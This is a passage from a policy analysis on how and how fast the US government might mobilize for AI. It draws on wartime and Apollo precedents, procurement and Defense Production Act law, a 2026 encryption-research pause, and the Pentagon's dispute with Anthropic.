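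A large cyber or biological attack would create a strong demand for action but no obvious reason to build more capable AI. The attack would support the case for racing if investigators blamed a foreign government, and the case for restrictions if they traced it to an American company's model. A biological attack could bring back something like Operation Warp Speed, with the health department paying for vaccines and AI serving as one of the tools.

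Smaller incidents in 2026 have mostly increased the demand for control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by Vinh Nguyen, the former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, refers to incidents in which OpenAI compromised the technology company Hugging Face and a range of institutions around the world. In September Trump suggested that the government would watch the industry through the Justice Department, but by the end of the month he had settled for promises from the companies about security, testing and board oversight. These incidents can't show how Congress would react to an attack that killed people.

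### Triggers that few would see

A president could act on a secret report about AI, as Roosevelt did on the atomic bomb. Private companies have already bought the hardware and hired the researchers, so the president could change what they work on without asking Congress to fund the whole effort.

Proof that AI was speeding up its own development would affect officials much as the MAUD report did. It would be a technical finding, hard for voters to see but alarming to anyone who accepted it, because a small lead in AI might then turn into a large one. Measurements already suggest that AI is making AI research faster, but acceleration is a matter of degree, so there may never be a date on which somebody proves it. The physicists of 1941 had a more definite question, and could estimate how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. AI companies also hold the evidence, and they have commercial reasons to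 advertise their progress and to conceal how they made it. Officials would want their own assessment, as Bush did before he went to Roosevelt, and the decision to mobilize might depend on which company heads and intelligence officials the president trusted.

A secret security discovery has already happened. Encryption protects payments, messages and software because it relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a practical amount of time. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government and AI companies had been privately discussing a threat to encryption since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and intercepts communications, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that might break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they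 plausibly could with enough computing power. They also told the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The government then asked the companies to pause. The anonymous sources in Geo News said that Anthropic has held back work of this kind since October, that Google's nearly stopped in November, and that OpenAI had also paused. According to VandeHei, it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption.

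On 2 December the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics to resist quantum computers. In June Trump had given federal agencies until 2030 and 2031 to protect their most important systems and until 2035 to finish the job.

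Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the new post-quantum standards, and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also planned to move their own systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

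In their statement, the two companies did not mention a pause, and they cited with approval the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. A day later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was friendlier towards the government in a podcast. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and thought that officials were right to decide who sees such work and when. The two positions are compatible if the companies accept the government's authority but want it used sparingly.

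The NSA may want much more than a pause. It has shown the companies proposed rules that would require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit what customers can do with commercial models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would carry on with the research. One of Reuters's sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, a long delay if China is only 90 days behind. But the 90-day figure is limited evidence here, because it describes AI models in general and Anthropic stopped only one line of research.

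The cryptography episode arguably met all four conditions. The companies had a technical result, officials feared a rival, the agency had access to the top of the government, and both the agency and the companies could act at once. From a simple reading of the historical cases, one would have expected more research. Instead, the government slowed the research and sped up the defence against it, probably because both countries depend on encryption and the United States, with its large digital economy, has much to lose if the methods spread.

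A restriction can still come before a mobilization. American physicists began withholding papers on fission in 1940, more than a year before Roosevelt committed to serious research on the bomb. The NSA could also use clearances and early access to do its own code-breaking research with the companies' models. The public pause would then be a poor guide to what was happening, though there is no public evidence that the NSA is doing this.

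The episode also weakens Levin and Maas's 2020 argument that a secret sprint by the United States or China would at least have caused persistent rumours. At least three companies and two government bodies knew about the cryptography findings, yet they stayed secret for months. A sprint would involve far more people, as well as buildings and power lines that outsiders could photograph. But its first steps, such as a presidential decision and a request to a few executives, could easily stay hidden for two or three months, the time between the draft MAUD report and Roosevelt's commitment.

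### What the United States has done so far

The oldest American proposal, and still the boldest, came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project-like program for AI. The commission also wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the highest defence priority rating for the things they need, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders first. Together these measures would have been a mobilization. But the commission can only advise, and two years later the United States has no such program.

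President Trump's order of 24 November 2025 on the Genesis Mission aims to speed up science by using AI, and more capable AI is at most a by-product. It gave the Energy Department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show a working AI system on at least one of them. The mission's budget is small, so it matters to a forecaster mainly because it gives the government some practice working with AI companies and a place to put a larger project.

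On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The definition could matter a great deal if later laws or emergency orders depended on it, but the change of name gives nobody money or priority. The same day he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. They committed to stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of their most advanced work, and the accord encourages them to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump has called it "morally binding", which suggests it is not legally binding. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest owners of data centres, are not among the six, so the accord would be an incomplete basis for pooling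 the country's computing power.

Five days after the summit, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and keep the United States in the lead. He did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its members are more powerful than those of the 1939 uranium committee. Trump also promised that the force would consult widely, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists groups ranging from AI companies to religious organizations.

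The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that this began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The members agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, and one member will build a system for companies to report incidents. They did not discuss new laws or rules. In 1961, Johnson needed only eight days to answer Kennedy's much narrower question about space. The force's wider task and longer deadline make it look more like a policy review than the start of a crash program.

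Nguyen expects the force to let the six companies set up a self-regulatory body, while the government offers voluntary guidance and considers whether it needs stronger powers. Clayton oversaw a similar body, through which American brokers regulate themselves, when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. The NSA's part looks much less voluntary. According to VandeHei, it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The Pentagon had already gone further when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the military use of its models.

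None of this amounts to a mobilization yet. Officials have declared AI urgent and put senior people in charge, but they have not given it exceptional public money, priority for scarce materials or broad exemptions from ordinary rules. Most of the new activity concerns controlling AI. That work could still shorten the time between an AI shock and a government commitment, as the creation of NASA did for Apollo. When the shock comes, the government may already have a task force, a legal definition, a reporting system and security officials who know the companies' unreleased models. In the historical cases the commitment followed the decisive change within six days to three months, and the groundwork for AI makes the lower half of that range more plausible than it was in 2024. A request to Congress for tens of billions of dollars would be a much clearer sign of mobilization than another announcement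 comparing AI to the Manhattan Project.

### China's plans

China has published ambitious plans for AI, but they don't describe a single rush to AGI. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on using AI throughout industry, science and public services, and aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. The best-known Chinese models still come from separate companies that compete with one another.

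A hidden Chinese project is possible, and published plans are weak evidence against one. Chinese analysts face the same difficulty with the United States, since anyone who read only American announcements would not have known about the NSA's requests until December. Either government could mistake the other's security measures for the start of a crash program. If American companies suddenly stopped publishing cryptographic research and started requiring clearances, Chinese officials might reasonably conclude that something important had happened. A restriction meant to prevent a race could therefore help start one, much as mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet weapons did.

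### Forecasts of a state takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a national AI project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to become deeply involved by 2027 or 2028, because he could not imagine it leaving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a start-up in San Francisco. The government might not buy the companies, which could instead agree to merge their efforts or work for the state roughly as defence contractors do. He expected the central research team to move to a secure site and intelligence officials to control its work closely.

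In *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, China brings most of its AI research together under state direction in mid-2026. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal the best American model, and the White House tightens its control over the leading company but decides against nationalizing it. Officials later plan to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to fill government orders first, to take computing power from the company's American rivals. In October 2027, after a leak alarms the public, the government and the company set up a joint oversight committee.

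Both works seem fairly accurate on timing so far. By late 2026 intelligence officials were reviewing unreleased models, worrying about Chinese theft and asking companies to stop research, about when Aschenbrenner expected the US government to start taking AI seriously. Both seem less accurate about the form that government involvement would take. American companies have not merged their research, no state project has taken their hardware, and there is no public sign that China has combined its laboratories. Most of the predicted dates have not arrived, so it is too early to call the forecasts wrong. It is also too early to say the NSA's involvement confirms them, since a government can restrict an industry for decades without taking it over.

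Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress, makes the opposing case by pointing to important technologies that stayed private. The aircraft and vaccine mobilizations support his argument but also show its limit. A forecaster who ruled out a government takeover in 1940 would have been right about most of the aircraft industry, but badly wrong if he had also expected production to follow its peacetime trend. Private ownership makes nationalization less likely, but it is weak evidence about whether the government will pay for more output or decide who gets it.

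Gibbons objects to the nuclear comparison, and the cryptography episode gives her some support. The bomb had one customer, and the state could keep the special materials it required in a few guarded places. Thousands of companies use AI, and someone can carry a mathematical discovery out of a laboratory in their head. Tooze's point about Wall Street also weakens the comparison, because a government that took over the companies would take over their debts and impatient investors too. These are good reasons to doubt that a national AI project would resemble Los Alamos, but weaker reasons to expect no mobilization, since officials can act on a bad comparison, as they did for years with the false one behind the missile gap.

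The NSA's success with a request may be the best evidence against an early takeover. A government that can get what it wants by asking has little reason to buy or seize a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But the companies gave up only a small part of their research, and customers hardly noticed. Handing over half of their computing power would cost them a large part of their income, and they would probably want payment or a legal order first.

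## Emergency powers and contracts without bidding

A government that wants a large share of a company's output needs either a contract or a legal order. Peacetime law makes both slow, so governments loosened it early in most of the mobilizations. Congress first loosened it 49 days after the German attack of May 1940, and went much further 11 days after Pearl Harbor. By 2020 the health and defence departments could rely mostly on powers that remained from earlier emergencies.

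### How the government normally buys

In 1940 most federal purchases followed an 1861 law. An official wrote a specification, advertised it, collected sealed bids and opened them in public on a fixed day. The lowest bidder who could do the work won the contract, and usually was not paid until delivery.

The modern process leaves more room for negotiation but has more steps. For a large order, an agency normally publishes a notice at least 15 days before it asks for offers, then gives companies at least 30 days to reply. After officials choose a supplier, a losing company can protest to GAO, which has up to 100 days to decide, and work usually stops in the meantime. These rules make favouritism and overpricing harder, but a big contract can easily take most of a year.

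### Aircraft and the end of sealed bids

Sealed bids work well for goods that several companies already make at a known cost. In May 1940 nobody knew what a bomber would cost when a factory built hundreds a month, and the government needed the losing bidders' factories as well as the winner's. On 28 June, 49 days after the German attack, a new law let the Navy negotiate directly with suppliers of ships and aircraft. It also let Roosevelt move military orders ahead of private ones. The Army received a similar power to negotiate four days later.

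Aircraft makers were still slow to sign contracts. A 1934 law capped their profits on military planes, and they feared owning half-empty factories after the war. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that a capitalist country preparing for war has to let business make money from it. On 8 October, 151 days after the attack, Congress suspended the profit cap and let companies deduct the cost of new defence plants from their taxable income over five years. The October date may be more useful to an AI forecaster than the June one, because AI companies are also private, and a law that lets officials skip the bidding doesn't oblige a company to accept their terms.

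The First War Powers Act of 18 December 1941 was much broader. It let the president free agencies from the ordinary laws on making and changing contracts whenever he thought this would help the war. Agencies could also pay suppliers in advance. Roosevelt passed the power to the Army and Navy on 27 December. The War Production Board, which directed industry, made negotiation the normal way to award contracts in March 1942, 86 days after Pearl Harbor. Sealed bids then required special permission.

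Officials saved more time with letter contracts, which let a company start work and be paid before the two sides had agreed on the full terms. This weakened the government's bargaining position, because officials couldn't easily walk away over the price once a company had hired workers and ordered steel. Du Pont, the chemical company that built the Hanford plutonium plants, began under a letter contract, but price was hardly an issue because the company asked only for its costs and a fee of one dollar.

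### Research contracts without competition

Bush's National Defense Research Committee, and the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) that absorbed it in 1941, chose contractors by reputation, because a research laboratory can't bid on a specification for something nobody has invented. A typical contract committed a university to investigate a problem and report by a certain date, without promising a working device. The government repaid direct costs plus an allowance for overheads, which for universities was at first about half of the payroll, and aimed to leave the contractor with neither a profit nor a loss.

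MIT's radar laboratory is the best example. The committee picked MIT without a competition in October 1940, and the laboratory's first-year budget was $455,000. By 1945 it employed almost 4,000 people, and MIT had received more than $100 million from OSRD, mostly for radar. No official in 1940 could have written a specification for that work. Because the contract paid for work rather than a product, the committee could keep adding tasks and money as the physicists learned what was possible.

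The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, who have studied this system in the most detail, assembled OSRD's contract records and linked them to patents for *America, Jump-Started* (2023). OSRD spent about $536 million and signed more than 2,200 contracts. About half the contract money went to MIT, Caltech, Harvard and Columbia. Gross and Sampat compared patenting across pairs of county and technology, such as electronics around Boston. Before the war, patenting followed similar trends in the pairs that would receive more OSRD support and those that would receive less. Afterwards it rose more in the heavily supported pairs, and the gap lasted until at least the 1970s.

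These results are good evidence that contracts without bidding could produce useful research on a large scale. They are weaker evidence that skipping the bidding caused the success, because the study doesn't include a comparison with wartime laboratories that won funding in open competitions. OSRD also chose strong institutions in promising fields, which might have grown anyway, and similar trends before the war only partly rule out that possibility.

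In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2023), Gross and Sampat are cautious about copying OSRD in other crises. OSRD had military customers who knew what they needed and would use the results at once, so its research quickly reached the field. AI companies already have millions of customers, so a government that bought their research could do less than Bush did to get it into use.

### Priority and land for the atomic bomb

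The Manhattan Project needed a high priority rating, as well as money, to get steel and machinery quickly. In the summer of 1942 the bomb was rated only AA-3, below many other military orders. Groves drafted a letter giving the project access to AAA, the highest rating, and took it to Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, on 19 September. By Groves's account, Nelson refused until Groves threatened to tell the president that the project had to be abandoned because the board would not cooperate. Nelson signed the letter 345 days after Roosevelt had told Bush to move as quickly as possible.

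A priority rating changes who gets steel first but doesn't produce more of it. As wartime agencies marked more orders urgent, the ratings lost much of their meaning, and officials kept inventing higher ones. In November 1942 the War Production Board announced a different system, which divided the tonnage of steel, copper and aluminium among the main users. Because copper was scarce, the bomb project borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind electromagnets at Oak Ridge. AI has no comparable substitute for advanced chips, so a priority rating for AI would mostly take chips from other customers.

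The government also took land. On 29 September 1942 the War Department approved the acquisition of about 56,000 acres in Tennessee for Oak Ridge. Roughly 3,000 people had to leave, some with only a few weeks' notice. The department approved the Hanford purchase in February 1943. The next month about 1,500 residents around two farming towns received letters, which gave many of them 30 days to leave. The Wanapum, a Native American people, lost access to land where they had fished and wintered. Owners could go to court for a better price, and at Hanford juries often awarded more than the Army had offered, but the lawsuits did not stop construction.

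Officials may need to take very little land for AI. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four sites for private AI data centres, including Oak Ridge, all on land the government already owned.

### Apollo under peacetime law

NASA needed no emergency law for Apollo because peacetime law already allowed much of the wartime practice. Under a 1947 act, sealed bids remained the normal method for the armed services and later NASA, but they could negotiate contracts instead in 17 kinds of cases, including research and development.

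On 9 August 1961, 119 days after Gagarin's flight, NASA awarded its first big Apollo contract, for the guidance system, to another MIT laboratory without a competition. For the spacecraft, NASA asked companies for proposals in late July, received five in October, and had a large board of specialists score them. The board ranked the Martin Company first, but NASA's leaders chose North American Aviation, citing its experience with high-speed aircraft. They announced the choice on 28 November, 230 days after Gagarin's flight. North American started work under a letter contract in December, and the two sides did not sign the full contract until August 1963.

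NASA kept a real competition for Apollo's most important spacecraft and still met Kennedy's deadline for landing on the Moon. The competition took about four months of the 98-month program. Four months would be harder to fit into a mobilization as short as Operation Warp Speed.

### Warp Speed's inherited powers

Operation Warp Speed relied heavily on other transaction agreements, which are government deals outside most of the rules on ordinary contracts. Congress first gave NASA the authority to make them in 1958 and later extended it to the defence and health departments. Officials can negotiate almost every term, including who owns the patents and what records a company must keep. The Pentagon often made such agreements through a consortium, whose members had already signed general terms and could respond to a request within weeks. Pfizer's agreement of 21 July 2020 went through a consortium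 67 days after the operation's launch. It committed the government to 100 million doses, for $1.95 billion, before the trials had ended.

The flexibility made oversight harder. In a 2021 review of pandemic contracting, GAO found that the health department had recorded about $1.5 billion of these agreements as ordinary contracts, so anyone reading the federal spending database would have assumed the usual rules applied.

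Officials also used the Defense Production Act to put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies by December 2020, according to GAO. The ratings moved vaccine makers ahead of other customers for equipment and materials such as glass vials, but could also delay other medicines that needed the same supplies.

The vaccine makers were also protected from most lawsuits. A 2005 law lets the health secretary shield the makers of emergency medical products from liability for anything short of wilful misconduct. The secretary did so for COVID-19 on 10 March 2020, 66 days before Warp Speed launched. People injured by the products have to apply to a federal compensation program instead. By June 2024, the program had received about 13,000 claims over COVID-19 products and decided only about a quarter of all its claims, according to a later GAO review. Congress has passed no equivalent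 law for AI companies.

| Case | Ordinary step that officials skipped or changed | Date | Time since the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Sealed bids, Navy | 28 June 1940 | 49 days after the German attack |
| Aircraft | Sealed bids, Army | 2 July 1940 | 53 days after the German attack |
| Microwave radar | Competition for research work | October 1940 | about 1 month after the magnetron arrived |
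| All war production | Most contract law | 18 December 1941 | 11 days after Pearl Harbor |
| Atomic bomb | Place in the queue for materials | 19 September 1942 | about 14 months after the draft British report |
| Atomic bomb | Owners' consent to sell, Oak Ridge | 29 September 1942 | about 14 months after the draft British report |
| Apollo | Competition for the guidance system | 9 August 1961 | 119 days after Gagarin's flight |
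| Warp Speed | Liability for injuries | 10 March 2020 | 66 days before the launch |
| Warp Speed | Ordinary contract rules, Pfizer | 21 July 2020 | 67 days after the launch |

The table counts Warp Speed from its launch because no single event set it off. The legal powers came faster in later cases, mostly because Congress had already passed the laws. An AI mobilization would start with even more of these powers in place. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, was already the same flexible type that Warp Speed used. The first no-bid contract could therefore follow a president's decision almost immediately, and most of the delay would probably come from money, negotiations and lawsuits.

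### Limits on profit

Throughout the Second World War, Congress kept a ban on contracts that set the supplier's fee as a percentage of its costs. Such contracts had caused scandals in the First World War. If the fee is 10%, a company that lets a $1 million job grow to $2 million doubles its fee from $100,000 to $200,000. A fixed fee stays the same whatever the job costs, so the company gains nothing from waste but has little reason to economize. The 1940 laws and the First War Powers Act all included the ban. The Navy's law of June 1940 also capped fixed fees at 7% of the estimated cost.

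Congress added another limit during the war. In February 1942 the Supreme Court upheld profits of more than 22% that Bethlehem Steel had made on ships in the First World War, and left it to Congress to prevent a repeat. The Renegotiation Act, which became law on 28 April, 142 days after Pearl Harbor, let the government review a company's war profits and take back the excess. The reviews recovered about $11 billion, although most of this would have come back as taxes anyway. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1948.

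Neither limit fully passes this reference's test for a safeguard that survived, because there is no clear case of either one delaying production. They lasted partly for that reason. A company could start work at once and argue about its profits two years later. Settling disputes afterward works for money, which the government can take back, but not for a dangerous product after its release.

### The Defense Production Act, title by title

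Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 for the Korean War. The law originally had seven parts, called titles. In 1953 Congress let four expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Those four covered wages and prices, labour disputes, consumer and property loans, and the seizure of property. Titles I, III and VII remain.

Title I lets the president require a company to fill a government order before all others, to accept an order it doesn't want, and to distribute materials, services and facilities as he directs. To control how a material reaches the civilian market, he must also find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs in a less disruptive way. Agencies use the priority power all the time, mostly for routine military orders.

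Title III allows loans, loan guarantees, grants and promises to buy, so that companies will build capacity they would not build on their own. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act since the 2020 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone. That is about a quarter of the $122 billion a year that Berg and Ho gave as the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak, so Title III could fund a serious AI program if Congress provided the money. The purposes listed in the 2027 request include chemicals, minerals and missiles. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single shortage normally need an act of Congress, though an emergency can lift some of the conditions.

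Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. President Joe Biden used this power in a 2023 order that made AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests, which Trump later revoked. The title also lets the government arrange voluntary agreements among competitors, with some protection from antitrust law. A plan to pool computing power would probably need such an agreement, since rival companies that coordinated their production on their own could break the law. Another provision protects companies from damages for complying with an order under the act. This clearly helps a supplier whose private customers sue over late deliveries, but whether it would cover harm done by an AI model is much less clear.

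The Supreme Court set the best-known limit on such powers in 1952. President Harry Truman feared that a strike would stop the supply of steel for the Korean War, and on 8 April he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. He relied on his general powers as president instead of a specific law. The Court ruled against him six to three on 2 June, and the mills went back to their owners. A president who tried to take over an AI company would face the same objection, and the part of the Defense Production Act that allowed seizures lapsed in 1953.

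The act also keeps expiring. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The earlier lapse included the whole Gulf War, when the government relied on other laws to put military orders first. A lapse stops agencies from issuing new priority-rated contracts but leaves existing ones in force, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Agencies can arguably still place new orders under those contracts.

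The Defense Production Act was most recently due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, would move that date to 11 December. The stopgap spending law that included these extensions was signed on 2 September, after votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. On 8 October the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million in new Title III money for oil refineries in *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), which suggests the extension took effect. In early December the act therefore appeared to be days from expiring again.

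A House bill, which a committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would renew the act for five years and restrict the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress, so the restriction would make him act publicly but do little to stop him. Past amendments have often broadened the act. Adam Levin (2025), an analyst for Congress, told a House committee that lawmakers had expanded the act's definition of national defence over the years.

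### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, whose AI model, Claude, it had been using since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon had asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

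The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. Or he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

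The next day, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the legality of the threat depends on what the government demands. Priority access to the product that Anthropic already sells would be easy to defend. But the power to force a company to accept new kinds of work, or to control how it distributes its services, has barely been tested since the Korean War.

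The Pentagon's most likely demand was the same Claude without the contractual limits. The government could argue that the model would be identical and only the terms of sale would change, and that Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that it does not sell Claude without those limits to anyone, so the government would be ordering a new product. Commerce Department rules normally let a company refuse a priority order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thought the question was close, but that the law's breadth arguably favoured the government.

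An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer resisted certain tasks would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Courts have become sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under vague laws, and forcing a company to change a model's values might violate its freedom of speech. In 2016 a judge in New York refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, although that case involved a weaker law. Rozenshtein's analysis treats both sides' arguments carefully, but in March he filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the case that followed.

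Nobody tested these arguments, because the government carried out its other threat instead. Amodei refused the demand on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that defence contractors could not do business with it. On 3 March he made the designation formal under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases. The Pentagon also used an older law that covers only military supply chains.

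Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the laws go to different courts. It asked the federal appeals court in Washington to pause the designation during the case. The judges refused on 8 April. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

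Anthropic won in California on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The designation rested on a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Lin also pointed out that the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential, days before officials declared it a danger. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that her ruling permanently blocked the designation under the military law but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

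On 25 September, the Washington court reached the opposite result, upholding the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one and citing "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

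The two rulings can both stand for now because they concern different laws, but they treat the government's motives very differently. Lin looked closely at what officials had said and done, while the Washington majority deferred to their judgement about security. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects them to grant the request, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

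Anthropic's two restrictions offered some protection, and the company kept them despite serious consequences, but they were only contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used Claude. Hegseth also told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and Rozenshtein noted reports that rival companies had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. One supplier's limits are much less effective when the government can buy from another. They would be more effective if the Pentagon could not do without that supplier's model, but the Pentagon would then also have a better case for using the Defense Production Act.

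The dispute also suggests how quickly courts might check an AI mobilization. Lin's final ruling came 181 days after Trump's order, and the Washington court's came 206 days after the formal designation. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, and the Supreme Court took only 55 days to return the steel mills in 1952. But if the courts move as slowly as they did for Anthropic, a final ruling could take about as long as Warp Speed took from its launch to its first authorized vaccine.

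## Running steps in parallel and building before tests were finished

A fast contract saves weeks or months at the start of a project, but the mobilizations saved more time later by overlapping steps that engineers normally do in order. They backed several technical routes before anyone knew which would work. They also used at-risk production, which means making or ordering a product in quantity before tests have shown that it works. Both methods mean knowingly spending money on things that may prove useless.

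### Several routes to the same goal

Suppose a government backs n independent routes and each has a chance p of working. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With six routes at p = 0.3, that is 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88%. Each extra route adds less than the one before. The second raises the chance by 21 percentage points and the sixth by about 5.

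Real routes are rarely independent, because they often share a part, a supplier or a scientific assumption. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared flaw would ruin all six. If each route still has a 30% chance of success overall, it has a 37.5% chance when the flaw is absent. The chance of at least one success is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.625^6), or about 75%, even though each route is as likely to succeed as before. Adding more routes exposed to the same flaw could not raise that chance above 80%.

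In the spring of 1942 the bomb project had four possible ways to make the material for a bomb. Three of them separated uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only about 1% heavier. Gaseous diffusion forced a uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. The electromagnetic method sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. The centrifuge spun the gas so that the heavier molecules moved outwards. The fourth way was to use a nuclear reactor, then called a pile, to turn uranium-238 into plutonium.

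On 23 May 1942 the scientists in charge could not choose between the four methods and recommended pushing all of them towards production. The Department of Energy's history of the project suggests they were right not to choose, because expert opinion kept changing. The British MAUD report had dismissed everything except gaseous diffusion. That autumn the American committee considered backing only the electromagnetic method, until Conant talked it out of this. Within weeks a review led by Warren Lewis of MIT ranked gaseous diffusion first and recommended only a small electromagnetic plant. By 1944 the British had given up on gaseous diffusion and wanted to expand the electromagnetic plant.

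The centrifuge was the only method dropped, in November 1942, after vibration kept breaking the test machines. It later became the world's main way of enriching uranium. In December 1942, Bush (1942), in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, explained that officials had hoped to be down to one or two methods by then but did not think it safe to go below three. He estimated the cost at $150 million for the diffusion plant, $100 million for the plutonium plant and $10 million for a small electromagnetic plant.

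The routes shared some weaknesses. Physicists put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at 95% or better. If it didn't, all three separation methods would fail, and plutonium was the hedge against that. The amount of material needed was a bigger problem, and each increase in the estimate set back every route. In June 1942 the estimate was 5 to 10 kilograms, and by December it was about 15, or 25 for an efficient bomb. In July 1943 Los Alamos warned that a bomb would take three times as much as earlier estimates had indicated.

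No single separation plant was sufficient. In early 1944 the diffusion plant still lacked a good enough barrier, and the electromagnetic plant produced too little. Groves decided to have the diffusion plant enrich the uranium partway and the electromagnetic plant finish the work. In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told him about a fifth method, liquid thermal diffusion, which reviewers had passed over in 1940 and 1942 but the Navy had kept working on. Groves gave a contractor 90 days from 27 September to start up a plant with 2,142 separating columns, compared with 100 in the Navy's. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from this combination of plants. The formula treats each route as a success or a failure, so it leaves out the value of partial successes that engineers can combine.

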